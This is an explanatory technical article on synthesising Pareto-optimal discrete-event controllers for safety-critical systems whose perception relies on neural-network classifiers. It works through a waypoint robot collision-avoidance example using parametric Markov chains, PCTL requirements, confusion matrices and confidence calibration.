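# Synthesis of Pareto-optimal discrete-event controllers for safety-critical systems with learned components

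## Controllers, events and learned classifiers

A discrete-event controller is the part of a system that selects a response to events that occur at particular moments, such as a request reaching a web server, a part arriving at a machine or a robot coming to a waypoint. Controller synthesis means computing this component automatically from a mathematical model of the system and a precise statement of its requirements. It matters most in safety-critical systems, whose failure could kill or injure people or do other serious damage. One difficulty is that the requirements usually conflict, so no single controller is best on all of them. For example, a more cautious robot is also slower. Another difficulty is that many machines now perceive their surroundings through a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training data rather than hand-written rules, and which gives wrong outputs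 for some inputs.

### Control by events

The most familiar controllers are continuous. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, for example, measures a quantity such as room temperature and keeps adjusting the heating according to the current error (the difference from the desired temperature), the error accumulated so far and how fast the error is changing. Its output is a number that can vary continuously. A discrete-event controller acts only when an event occurs, and its output is one of a short list of possible responses. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a web server that can process an incoming request with high or low priority. One machine can contain both kinds of controller. In a robot, a PID controller might hold the wheels at a steady speed while a discrete-event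 controller determines whether the robot should set off.

The running example used by Calinescu and colleagues is a robot that travels from A to B through a series of waypoints, perhaps to inspect infrastructure or carry goods across a warehouse. Another moving agent may cross its path. At each waypoint, the robot checks for this agent and, if it finds it nearby, assesses whether travelling to the next waypoint would put them on a collision course. The controller then has the robot either proceed or wait and check again. A collision would not be catastrophic, but it would damage and delay the robot, so the probability of completing the journey without a collision must be at least 0.9. Beyond that minimum, the designers want to maximise this probability and minimise journey time, but these aims conflict because waiting takes time.

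The theory of such controllers dates from the 1980s. *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018) recounts that control theory at that time dealt mainly with systems described by differential equations. Factories, road traffic and databases did not fit because their states change in jumps, at irregular moments. Their designers relied on simulation and trial and error, often without clearly distinguishing the controller from the system it controlled. Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham introduced a clear distinction between the two.

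Ramadge and Wonham (1989), in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, model a machine as having three states, idle, working and down, and events that move it between them. They divide events into controllable ones, which an outside agent called a supervisor can prevent, and uncontrollable ones, such as a breakdown. The supervisor observes events as they occur and after each one decides which controllable events to disable. Any event it leaves enabled may still happen. Ramadge and Wonham proved that, among all the behaviours a supervisor can enforce within a given specification, one restricts the system least, and they gave a procedure for computing it.

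Their best-known example is a five-room maze containing a cat and a mouse. Each one-way door admits only one of the animals, and the supervisor can shut every door except one of the cat's. The animals must never share a room, and both must always be able to return to their starting rooms. The computed supervisor lets either animal move while both are in their starting rooms. If the cat leaves, the supervisor keeps the mouse's room shut; if the mouse leaves, the supervisor keeps the cat locked in and lets the mouse enter only rooms from which it can return.

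Wonham and colleagues remember a reception that ranged from indifference to hostility, including a reviewer who thought finite automata did not belong in control engineering. The size of the state space was a more lasting obstacle, and researchers are still working on it. Ten machines with five states each have 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, joint states, and the count grows exponentially with the number of machines. In *Robust Exploration in Directed Controller Synthesis via Reinforcement Learning with Soft Mixture-of-Experts*, Ubukata, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained search policies to find a valid controller without building the whole state space, and tested them on a benchmark in which landing aircraft must not collide.

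The classical theory models what can happen but not how often, which is too coarse for the robot. In principle, the other agent could be on a collision course every time the robot looks, and then no safe controller would get the robot to B. A designer who knows that this is very unlikely can ask for a more useful guarantee that takes probability into account. *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Yin, Gao and Yu, 2024) distinguishes guarantees for two kinds of model. In a non-deterministic model, which lists possible outcomes without probabilities, the guarantee must hold whatever the environment does. In a stochastic model, which gives each outcome a probability, the guarantee is that the system meets its specification with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small permitted chance of failure.

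Methods for computing such probabilities developed separately, in computer science. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, trace them to algorithms from the 1980s for checking programs that make random choices. For a long time researchers used them to analyse systems that had already been designed, such as communication protocols, airbags and pacemakers. More recently, and most visibly in robotics, researchers have increasingly used them to compute the controller itself.

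### Markov chains

The simplest probabilistic model for this purpose is the Markov chain. It has a finite set of states, including a starting state, and a fixed probability of moving from each state to each state in one time step. The probabilities out of any state add up to 1. The next state depends only on the present state, so the state must include any relevant history. For example, a model of a machine that wears out with age would need separate states for "working, new" and "working, old".

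Ramadge and Wonham's three-state machine becomes a Markov chain as soon as its moves have probabilities. The ones below are invented.

| From | to Idle | to Working | to Down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Working | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Down | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |

Suppose the machine has just started a job, and let *p* be the probability that it finishes before it breaks down. In the next step it finishes with probability 0.72, breaks down with probability 0.08, or carries on working with probability 0.20. If it carries on, its probability of finishing before a breakdown is still *p*. So *p* = 0.72 + 0.20*p*, which gives *p* = 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.9.

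Average durations can be calculated in the same way. Each step that the machine spends in the state Down adds 1 to a run's total. Modellers call the number added at each step a reward, even when it measures something undesirable. The expected total *r* for one breakdown satisfies *r* = 1 + 0.75*r*, so a repair takes four steps on average. The robot's two quantities of interest, the probability of arriving before any collision and the expected time until arrival, take the same form. A controller alters some of the probabilities in the table, and so changes both quantities.

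### Comparing controllers on two counts

Suppose that calculations of this kind have produced the following figures for three invented controllers.

| Controller | Probability of success | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 12.3 |
| B | 0.91 | 11.5 |
| C | 0.95 | 13.0 |

All three meet the 0.9 minimum. Controller A succeeds more often than C and takes less time, so there is no reason to choose C. One controller dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A is safer and B is faster. A controller is Pareto-optimal if no other permitted controller dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of objective values of all Pareto-optimal controllers. If A, B and C were the only permitted controllers, the front would be the points (0.97, 12.3) and (0.91, 11.5).

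Computing the front before choosing a controller is useful because few people can say in advance how much extra time they would accept for more safety, whereas most can look at a list of real options and say which they prefer. A designer who can fix an exchange rate between safety and time could instead optimise a single score. Moving from B to A adds six percentage points of success and 0.8 units of time, or about 0.13 units per point. A designer who would accept more than that per point should choose A, and one who would not should choose B. C is not the best choice at any exchange rate. Kwiatkowska and colleagues also describe computing the front first for robots, where the trade-off is between battery life and mission time.

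### Correct by construction

Engineers ordinarily write a controller first and then look for faults. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued in his *ACM Turing Lecture 1972* that testing can reveal bugs but is "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". He was also dissatisfied with writing a program first and proving it correct later, because the proof then becomes an extra burden on a design chosen without proof in mind. He wanted programmers to develop the program and its proof together, so that the needs of the proof would guide the design. His *Formal Techniques and Sizeable Programs* describes techniques for small programs that came close to this, in which the programmer derives the program so that it must satisfy the proof's requirements.

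In controller synthesis, an algorithm derives the controller from the designer's requirements and a model of the system. In verification, by contrast, the designer supplies a finished controller, and a tool checks whether the system under that controller meets its requirements. If it does not, the designer changes something and tries again. A synthesis procedure outputs only controllers that satisfy the requirements in the given model, which is what "correct by construction" means. Kress-Gazit, Lahijanian and Raman (2018), in *Synthesis for Robots*, add that most of the algorithms they review are also complete, meaning that they find a controller whenever one exists. If a complete algorithm finds no controller, this proves that the task as stated is impossible.

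"Correct by construction" is a weaker guarantee than it sounds. Kress-Gazit and colleagues write that it "does not mean that a robot will never fail", because success in the physical world depends on how faithful the model is. In the three-state machine, a small modelling error is enough to make the guarantee wrong. If the true chance of a breakdown per working step is 0.16 and the chance of finishing is 0.64, the probability of finishing a job is 0.64 / 0.80 = 0.8. Someone who had certified the machine at 0.9 would have done the arithmetic correctly but used inaccurate probabilities. Where the requirement is itself a probability, the specification allows some failures, so a robot that collides on one journey in ten can be correct by construction.

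### When the controller acts on a report

Kress-Gazit and colleagues assume that a robot's rich sensor data reaches the controller as simple true-or-false symbols such as "person detected". Their review does not cover how these symbols are produced. In a growing number of systems, they come from a classifier, a function that takes a list of numbers and returns one of a fixed set of classes. The robot's classifier takes the horizontal and vertical distance to the other agent, along with that agent's speed, angle and angular velocity, and returns either "on collision course" or "not on collision course". It is a neural network trained on examples, and it is not guaranteed to classify new ones correctly.

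Engineers measure how often the classifier is wrong by running it on test examples whose true class they know. They count the results in a confusion matrix, which has a row for each true class and a column for each reported class. Calinescu and colleagues used 49,000 test examples for the robot. Their counts add up to the following totals.

| True situation | Reported: collision course | Reported: clear | Total |
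|---|---|---|---|
| Collision course | 5,088 | 533 | 5,621 |
| Clear | 9,713 | 33,666 | 43,379 |

The overall accuracy of 79 per cent is almost no use to a designer, because a program that answered "clear" every time would score 89 per cent on the same examples and never prevent a collision. The rows are more useful. They show that the classifier recognises 90.5 per cent of true collision courses, misses the other 9.5 per cent, and raises a false alarm in 22 per cent of the clear cases. The columns show that only about a third of the 14,801 alarms are genuine. That proportion would change if collision courses were more common than in the test set, but the row percentages need not, so they are the natural ones to build into a model.

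A controller that makes the robot wait when it is on a collision course and proceed otherwise would be perfectly safe if it knew the true situation. Connected to this classifier, it will send the robot ahead in roughly one in ten of the situations where it should wait, and hold it back in more than one in five of those where the way is clear. The robot is then both less safe and slower than calculated. A designer can compensate, for instance by sometimes making the robot wait even after a "clear" report, but every such change adds delay, and how much waiting is worthwhile depends on the error rates.

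Supervisory control theory has long dealt with supervisors that observe only some events. In the basic version that Wonham and colleagues describe, a fixed rule determines which events reach the supervisor unchanged and which never reach it. A classifier, by contrast, sometimes reports the wrong class, and the controller cannot directly detect when this happens, so a probabilistic model is appealing. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) models the sensor and network together as a source of random reports, whose probabilities for each true state come from recorded data. It combines this model with the rest of the system in one Markov chain, which it uses to check an existing controller.

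A misreading of this sort contributed to a death on a public road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019), in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, investigated the death of a woman struck by an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. According to the preliminary findings, reported by KQED in *NTSB: Uber Self-Driving Car Had Disabled Emergency Brake System Before Fatal Crash*, the car's sensors detected her about six seconds before impact as she walked her bicycle across the road. The software classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle, with varying predictions of her path. It determined that the car had to brake only 1.3 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43 miles an hour and was about 25 metres from her. The car's emergency brake system had also been disabled.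 Vehicles in service still have perception problems. Campbell (2026), in *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxi may be confused by smoke*, reported a software recall in July 2026.

A designer has to decide what the robot does with the classifier it has, even though a better one would help. DeepDECS, the method of Calinescu and colleagues, computes controllers that respond only to the classifier's reports, and whose guaranteed probability of success and expected time take wrong reports into account.

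## The model of all possible controllers

A single Markov chain can represent every possible controller if the controller's choices are left as unknowns. Replacing the unknowns with numbers gives the chain for one particular controller, from which a designer can compute that controller's probability of success and expected time. Comparing controllers by building a separate chain for each is practical for three candidates, but not for a robot that may wait with any probability between 0 and 1, because it has infinitely many possible controllers.

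### Markov chains with unknowns

Suppose we do not yet know how often the three-state machine of the previous section breaks down. Let *b* be the probability that a working step ends in a breakdown. The machine still has a 0.20 chance of carrying on working, so it finishes with probability 0.80 − *b*. The probability of finishing a job before a breakdown is then (0.80 − *b*) / 0.80, or 1 − 1.25*b*. This formula covers every version of the machine, including the two from before, where *b* = 0.08 gives 0.9 and *b* = 0.16 gives 0.8.

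The machine is now a parametric Markov chain. To define it, Calinescu and colleagues start from an ordinary Markov chain, a tuple (*S*, *s*₀, *P*, *L*, *R*). *S* is the set of states, *s*₀ is the initial state and *P* gives the transition probabilities. *L* attaches labels such as "done" to states, and *R* is a set of reward structures, each of which assigns non-negative numbers to states and transitions. In a parametric Markov chain, the probabilities and rewards may be rational functions of some parameters, meaning ratios of polynomials such as (1 − *x*)/*y*.

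Jansen, Junges and Katoen (2022), in *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models*, call a choice of numbers for all the parameters an instantiation. It must produce a Markov chain, so *b* can be any number from 0 to 0.80. Even this one parameter has uncountably many permitted values, each giving a different ordinary chain.

One of their examples imitates a six-sided die by repeatedly flipping two coins, which land heads with unknown probabilities *x* and *y*. The probability of rolling one particular face is

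*x*(1 − *x*)(1 − *y*) / (1 − *xy*),

which is 1/6 when both coins are fair. Both *x* and 1 − *x* appear because the first coin has to land heads at one point and tails at another. If it always lands the same way, this face never comes up. Parameters that occur in several places often create trade-offs of this kind, and a robot's probability of waiting is one of them: raising it prevents collisions but adds delay.

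### States and turns

DeepDECS gives the chain a particular structure. Each state is a tuple (*z*, *k*, *t*, *c*). The system state *z* records what the robot is doing, for example looking for another agent or travelling. The environment class *k* is 1 if the robot is on a collision course and 2 if it is not. The control setting *c* is the controller's latest choice, either to wait or to proceed. Finally, *t* is a turn counter with the values 1, 2 and 3, which forces events to happen in a fixed order:

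- At *t* = 1 the system moves. Only *z* can change, and the system may make several moves before the turn passes on.
- At *t* = 2 the system observes its environment. The class *k* takes a new value at random, and the turn passes to the controller.
- At *t* = 3 the controller chooses a new setting *c*, and the turn goes back to the system.

This order isolates the controller, whose parameters appear only on transitions out of states with *t* = 3. Every other transition describes the robot or its surroundings. In this section's model, the controller responds to the true value of *k*, so Calinescu and colleagues call this the perfect-perception model.

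The robot model covers one leg of the journey, from one waypoint to the next. Let *w*₁ be the probability that the controller chooses to wait when the robot is on a collision course, and *w*₂ the probability that it chooses to wait when the robot is not. In one possible run, the robot waits once and then finds that the other agent has gone.

| Turn | Event | Probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
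| System | The robot looks and finds another agent | 0.8 | 0 |
| System | The robot begins a collision check | 1 | 0 |
| Environment | The robot is on a collision course | 0.25 | 0 |
| Controller | The setting becomes "wait" | *w*₁ | 0 |
| System | The robot waits and goes back to looking | 1 | 5 |
| System | The robot looks and finds nobody | 0.2 | 0 |
| System | The robot travels to the next waypoint | 1 | 9.95 |

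This run has probability 0.8 × 0.25 × *w*₁ × 0.2 = 0.04*w*₁ and takes 14.95 time units. The travel time comes from simulations in which the robot drove towards a goal 10 units away at 1 unit per second and counted as having arrived within 0.05 units of it. A robot that proceeds while on a collision course takes another 2.57 time units on average.

Calinescu and colleagues wrote the model in the language of PRISM, a program for probabilistic model checking. A PRISM model consists of modules, and this one has four: the robot, the other agent, the controller and the turn counter. Each module contains commands, which pair a condition with a list of possible changes and their probabilities. With the parameter renamed, the controller's command for a robot on a collision course is

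`[decide] t=3 & k=1 -> w1:(wait'=true) + (1-w1):(wait'=false);`

The turn module also has a command named "decide", which sets *t* back to 1. PRISM executes commands that share a name in a single step, so the turn passes on when the controller makes its choice.

Calinescu and colleagues estimate that an engineer familiar with probabilistic model checking needs a few hours to write such a model for a small or medium-sized system. Engineers without this background can draw activity diagrams, which resemble flowcharts and are already used by many software engineers, and translate them into PRISM models with the tool from *QANAD* (Ye, Yan and Gerasimou, 2024). They can also leave some probabilities in the diagram open and have a synthesis program search for good values, although this step still needs some manual editing. Ye and colleagues tried the tool on a group of hospital delivery robots.

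### Which parameters the designer can choose

Two other numbers in the robot model could have been unknowns: the probability *p* that another agent is nearby and the probability *q* that the robot is then on a collision course. These are environment parameters, which a designer has to estimate, whereas *w*₁ and *w*₂ are controller parameters, which the designer is free to choose. Calinescu and colleagues set *p* to 0.8 and *q* to 0.25, and assume that such values come from records of earlier journeys.

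The algebra is the same for controller and environment parameters, but the designer asks different questions about them. The designer needs only one good value for a controller parameter, and Jansen and colleagues call the search for it the feasibility problem. If an environment parameter could lie anywhere in some range, the requirement should hold for every value in that range. They call this check region verification. DeepDECS fixes the environment parameters at their estimates before it searches for controllers, so its guarantees apply only to those estimates.

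In the general model, a controller parameter *x*(*z*, *k*, *c*, *c*′) is the probability that the controller changes the setting from *c* to *c*′ when the system is in state *z* and the environment in class *k*. For each combination of *z*, *k* and *c*, these probabilities add up to 1. If all of them are 0 or 1, the controller is deterministic and always responds to the same state in the same way. If they can take any value from 0 to 1, the controller is probabilistic and draws the next setting at random. The robot has only four deterministic controllers, one for each way of setting *w*₁ and *w*₂ to 0 or 1, while a probabilistic controller can set each of them to any value from 0 to 1.

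Deterministic controllers can be numerous too. *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the 2024 paper, describes a system that alerts inattentive drivers. Its optical, acoustic and haptic (touch-based) alerts can each be on or off, which gives eight settings. The controller assigns a setting to each of three levels of attentiveness, so there are 8³ = 512 possible controllers even with perfect perception.

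A parametric chain covers only the controllers that its states and parameters can express. In the general notation, the robot's probability of waiting could depend on the previous setting, and therefore on whether it has just waited, but the robot model uses the same *w*₁ and *w*₂ in both cases. The model therefore excludes a controller that always waits the first time and always proceeds the second time. To include controllers that count their waits, a designer would have to add a counter to the state and give each count its own parameters.

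Sharing a parameter between states can also represent a controller that cannot tell those states apart. Researchers usually study such controllers with partially observable Markov decision processes, which model choices made on incomplete information. Jansen and colleagues explain that finding a finite-memory controller that reaches a goal with a required probability in such a process is equivalent to solving the feasibility problem for a corresponding parametric chain.

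### Requirements in temporal logic

A program can search the design space automatically only if it can evaluate the requirements. DeepDECS expresses them in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), whose formulas describe the states and runs of a Markov chain. The simplest formulas are labels such as "done", which designers can combine with "not" (¬) and "and" (∧). Temporal operators build conditions on a whole run. In the table, A and B stand for any formulas about states.

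| Formula | Condition on the run |
|---|---|
| X A (next) | A is true in the next state |
| A U B (until) | B becomes true at some point, and A is true in every state before that |
| A U≤*k* B (bounded until) | The same, but B becomes true within *k* steps |
| F A (eventually) | A becomes true at some point; short for "true U A" |

The operator P gives the probability of the runs that meet a condition. The robot's constraint is

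P[¬collision U done] ≥ 0.9,

which means that the robot must reach the next waypoint without a collision on the way with probability at least 0.9. If the designer drops the "≥ 0.9", the formula stands for the probability itself, which is what the first objective maximises.

The "until" operator requires the robot to arrive. If the other agent never left and the robot always waited for it, the robot would never collide, but it would meet the condition with probability 0.

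Next and bounded until are useful for questions about particular moments and deadlines. The "next" probability that the robot's first look finds another agent is 0.8. With the controller that waits exactly when the robot is on a collision course, the probability of a collision-free arrival within two steps is 0.2, because the robot can arrive that soon only if it finds nobody. The probability rises to 0.8 within six steps and 0.96 within eleven steps, which are enough for one wait. These steps are transitions of the model and do not all take the same time.

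The model treats time as a reward, and the operator R gives the expected total of a reward. The second objective is to minimise R_time[F done], the expected time accumulated before the robot is done. This average includes runs with a collision and their extra 2.57 time units. PCTL can also total a reward over a fixed number of steps, written C≤*k*. The driver-alert system uses this form to total the risk over a 45-minute trip, which has no goal state.

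Since the model covers one leg, "done" means that the robot has reached the next waypoint. On their project website, *DeepDECS*, Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues also describe the task as limiting time and collision risk between two waypoints. The chance of a safe journey falls with each leg. If the robot completes each leg safely with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it completes ten legs safely with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. To reach 0.9 over ten legs, it would need a probability of almost 0.99 on each.

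### The synthesis problem

The inputs to the general problem are a parametric Markov chain, a design space *X* of permitted controller parameters, zero or more constraints, and at least one objective. Each constraint compares a PCTL probability or expected reward with a bound, using <, ≤, ≥ or >. Each objective is a PCTL probability or expected reward to minimise or maximise.

Every *x* in *X* gives an ordinary Markov chain *M*ₓ. Let *F* be the set of all *x* for which *M*ₓ satisfies every constraint. The solution is the Pareto set:

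{*x* in *F* : no *x*′ in *F* dominates *x*}.

"Dominates" has the same meaning as in the previous section. The Pareto set contains controllers and the Pareto front contains their objective values, so two controllers can share a point on the front.

Even finding one member of *F* can be hard. Jansen and colleagues report that the feasibility problem, with a single constraint on the probability of reaching a goal and any number of parameters, is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in many variables has a real root. If the number of parameters is fixed, an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time. Calinescu and colleagues consider an exact solution of the general synthesis problem infeasible, and usually closely approximate the Pareto set instead.

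### Solving the robot problem by hand

The perfect-perception robot is small enough to solve exactly. Each time it looks for another agent, one of five things happens.

| Situation and response | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is nearby | 0.2 | Safe travel |
| On collision course, waits | 0.2*w*₁ | Looks again |
| On collision course, proceeds | 0.2(1 − *w*₁) | Collision |
| Not on collision course, waits | 0.6*w*₂ | Looks again |
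| Not on collision course, proceeds | 0.6(1 − *w*₂) | Safe travel |

The 0.2 for being on a collision course is 0.8 × 0.25, and the 0.6 is 0.8 × 0.75. Let *D* = 1 − 0.2*w*₁ − 0.6*w*₂, the probability that the robot sets off after a given look instead of waiting.

Let *c* now stand for the probability that the leg involves a collision. Either the collision follows the first look, or the robot waits and faces the same probability *c* again. So

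*c* = 0.2(1 − *w*₁) + (0.2*w*₁ + 0.6*w*₂)*c*,

and solving for *c* gives

success = 1 − *c* = 1 − 0.2(1 − *w*₁) / *D*.

For the expected time, the robot always travels once, which takes 9.95. Let *e* be the expected extra time due to waits and collisions. A collision adds 2.57, and a wait adds 5 and then a further *e*, because the robot is back where it started. So

*e* = 2.57 × 0.2(1 − *w*₁) + (0.2*w*₁ + 0.6*w*₂)(5 + *e*).

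Since 2.57 × 0.2 = 0.514, this gives

time = 9.95 + [5(0.2*w*₁ + 0.6*w*₂) + 0.514(1 − *w*₁)] / *D*.

Software can derive such formulas for much larger chains. As a check on the formulas above, a robot that waits exactly when it is on a collision course has *w*₁ = 1, *w*₂ = 0 and *D* = 0.8, which give a probability of success of 1 and an expected time of 9.95 + 1/0.8 = 11.2.

These formulas count a collision only when the robot proceeds while on a collision course, which matches the definition that Calinescu and colleagues gave in words in 2022. The PRISM listing in the 2024 paper instead labels a state as a collision whenever the robot is about to travel and *k* = 1. Because *k* starts at 1 and changes only when the robot checks another agent's course, a robot that finds nobody at its first look counts as having collided. Taken literally, the listing gives a success probability of (0.6 −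 0.48*w*₂)/*D*, which never exceeds 0.75. Calinescu and colleagues nevertheless report controllers that meet the 0.9 bound, so the listing is probably not the exact model they analysed. The formula for time is the same either way.

The four deterministic controllers give the following results.

| *w*₁ | *w*₂ | Behaviour | Success | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Never waits | 0.8 | 10.464 |
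| 1 | 0 | Waits only when on a collision course | 1 | 11.200 |
| 0 | 1 | Waits only when not on a collision course | 0.5 | 18.735 |
| 1 | 1 | Waits until nobody is nearby | 1 | 29.950 |

The fastest controller never waits, because a collision adds 2.57 time units and a wait adds 5. A designer who minimised time alone would therefore get a robot that ignores other agents. This controller violates the constraint, since 0.8 is below 0.9. Of the two controllers that satisfy the constraint, the one that waits only when necessary is as safe as the other and much faster, so it is the only Pareto-optimal deterministic controller.

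Probabilistic controllers offer more choice. Waiting when the way is clear never helps, because it takes time and the situation may be worse when the robot next looks. In the formulas, raising *w*₂ always increases the expected time and never increases the probability of success, so every Pareto-optimal controller has *w*₂ = 0. The constraint then becomes *w*₁ ≥ 5/9, and raising *w*₁ from 5/9 to 1 makes the robot safer but slower. The Pareto set therefore consists of all controllers with *w*₂ = 0 and *w*₁ between 5/9 and 1, inclusive.

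At *w*₁ = 5/9, the robot succeeds with probability 0.9 and takes 10.832 time units on average. The front is a straight line from there to the point (1, 11.2), and each extra percentage point of success adds about 0.037 time units. Because this increase is small, most designers would presumably choose *w*₁ = 1. With perfect perception, any lower value means the robot sometimes sets off even though it is on a collision course.

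The controller with *w*₁ = 5/9 also has no safety margin. If the true probability of being on a collision course were 0.30 instead of 0.25, its probability of success would fall to about 0.88. The controller with *w*₁ = 1 would still succeed with probability 1, though it would take longer.

Results can also change abruptly when a parameter reaches 0 or 1. Suppose another agent were always nearby and the controller waited with the same probability *w* whether or not the robot was on a collision course. For any *w* below 1, the robot would eventually set off and succeed with probability 0.75. At *w* = 1 it would never set off, so its probability of success would drop to 0. Jansen and colleagues call an instantiation graph-preserving if it does not reduce the probability of any of the chain's possible transitions to 0. Setting *w* = 1 violates this condition because it removes the transition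 to "proceed". The actual robot model has no such jump because *D* is never less than 0.2, the probability that nobody is nearby.

The formulas also show how much the robot gains from knowing whether it is on a collision course. A robot that could detect another agent but not judge its course would have to wait with the same probability in both cases. To reach 0.9, it would have to wait five times out of six, and its expected time would be about 20.2, compared with 10.8 for perfect perception. A robot with an imperfect classifier can always match the 20.2 by ignoring the classifier's reports, but how much closer it can get to 10.8 depends on the classifier's errors.

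## Measuring the classifier's errors

The error rates of the robot's classifier, 9.5 per cent for collision courses and 22 per cent for clear cases, are averages over easy and hard cases. An agent that is far away and moving further off is presumably easy to classify, while one that will only just miss the robot is hard. A robot that could tell these cases apart while travelling could trust some reports more than others. DeepDECS therefore runs one or more tests, called runtime checks, on every input and measures the classifier's errors separately for each combination of results.

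### From counts to probabilities

A runtime check takes the classifier and one input, and returns "true" if the classifier is likely to be right about that input and "false" otherwise. Calinescu and colleagues compare using two such checks to asking whether a doctor is familiar with a patient's symptoms and whether the doctor is well rested. Someone who knows how often the doctor is right for each of the four combinations of answers can decide when to get a second opinion.

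With *n* checks, the procedure is as follows.

1. Collect test inputs that are representative of those the system will meet in operation, and whose true class is known.
2. Run the classifier and all *n* checks on every input.
3. Split the inputs into 2ⁿ groups, one for each combination *v* of check results.
4. Count a confusion matrix *C*ᵥ for each group.
5. Divide each count by the number of test inputs of that true class in all the groups together.

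If *N*ₖ is the number of test inputs whose true class is *k*, the last step gives

*p*(*k*, *k*′, *v*) = *C*ᵥ[*k*, *k*′] / *N*ₖ.

This is an estimate of the probability that the classifier reports class *k*′ and the checks return *v*, given that the true class is *k*. For each true class, the estimates add up to 1 over all reports and all groups. They approach the true probabilities as a representative test set grows. For a finite test set, a designer may prefer ranges to single numbers. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses interval Markov decision processes, in which a probability can lie anywhere in a given range.

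The procedure also works without any checks, using only one group and an ordinary confusion matrix. A designer may have to settle for this if, for example, the classifier's licence does not allow access to its inputs. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (Fan and Lin, 2025) uses a single matrix of this kind for its own classifier on the same robot problem. The classifier recognised 200 of 210 collision courses (95 per cent), but only 8 per cent after the inputs changed, so such estimates hold only for conditions like those of the test.

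For the original robot, Calinescu and colleagues illustrate the procedure with one check, that the classifier's confidence is at least 0.8. Of the 49,000 test inputs, 28,843 passed. The table divides each count in two ways.

| True situation | Check | Report | Count | Divided by class total | Divided by class total within group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision course | Passed | Collision course | 2,302 | 0.410 | 0.927 |
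| Collision course | Passed | Clear | 180 | 0.032 | 0.073 |
| Collision course | Failed | Collision course | 2,786 | 0.496 | 0.888 |
| Collision course | Failed | Clear | 353 | 0.063 | 0.112 |
| Clear | Passed | Collision course | 1,266 | 0.029 | 0.048 |
| Clear | Passed | Clear | 25,095 | 0.579 | 0.952 |
| Clear | Failed | Collision course | 8,447 | 0.195 | 0.496 |
| Clear | Failed | Clear | 8,571 | 0.198 | 0.504 |

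The first of the two probability columns follows the formula, dividing by 5,621 for collision courses and 43,379 for clear cases. Its four entries for each true class add up to 1, apart from rounding. The last column uses a separate divisor for each group. For example, it divides by 2,482 for the collision courses that passed the check, which gives the probability that the classifier reports a collision course when the robot is on one and the check has passed.

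Calinescu and colleagues state the formula correctly, but their worked example uses the probabilities in the last column, which cannot go into the model as they stand. When the robot observes its surroundings, the report and the check result arrive together, so the model needs one probability for each of the four possible pairs, and these must add up to 1 for each true class. The entries in the last column add up to 2. The program that builds the model takes the raw counts as input, so the error in the example may not have affected the published results.

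Multiplying each entry in the last column by the probability of the check result for its true class gives the correct column. Collision courses pass the check with probability 2,482 / 5,621 = 0.442, which gives 0.927 × 0.442 = 0.410. Clear cases pass more often, with probability 0.608, so the check result is some evidence about the true situation even before the robot looks at the report. Multiplying both classes by the overall pass rate of 0.589 would also make the sums equal 1, but it would discard this evidence.

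The benefit of the check is clearest when judged from what the robot can observe, which is the report and the check result but not the true situation. In the robot model, the probability of being on a collision course when another agent is nearby is 0.25. Bayes' rule, which calculates the probability of a cause from the evidence, then gives the following.

| Report | Check | Share of observations | Probability of a collision course |
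|---|---|---|---|
| Collision course | Passed | 12% | 82% |
| Collision course | Failed | 27% | 46% |
| Clear | Failed | 16% | 10% |
| Clear | Passed | 44% | 2% |

Without the check, the robot can distinguish only two cases, with probabilities of 57 and 4 per cent. The check lets a controller respond differently to the two kinds of alarm. The less reliable kind is more than twice as common as the other.

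A check does not have to be accurate for these probabilities to be right, because the counts show how informative each result is. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of a weather service that always predicts dry weather on rainy days and rain on dry ones, so its regular users learn to take an umbrella when it predicts dry weather.

### Calibrated confidence

The robot's classifier computes a score for each class, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and reports the class with the highest probability. That probability is its confidence. Reports with higher confidence should be right more often, but the confidence may overstate or understate how often they are right. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) call confidence calibrated if it matches the frequency of correct predictions, so that about 80 out of 100 predictions made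 with confidence 0.8 are correct.

"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" found that modern networks were often overconfident. On a set of images with 100 classes, an older five-layer network's average confidence was close to its accuracy, whereas a 110-layer network was more accurate but much too confident. The paper suggests that this happens because training rewards a network for giving a high probability to the correct class. Once the network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still improve its training score by becoming more confident, but this extra confidence is not justified on new examples.

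The remedy they recommend, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by one number *T*, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. As *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) sets out, the probability of class *k* becomes

exp(*z*ₖ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*),

where *z*ₖ is the score of class *k*. A higher *T* makes the probabilities more equal. To find *T*, an engineer takes labelled examples, ideally ones not used in training, and chooses the value that minimises the sum of −log(probability given to the true class). This sum penalises a network heavily for being confident and wrong.

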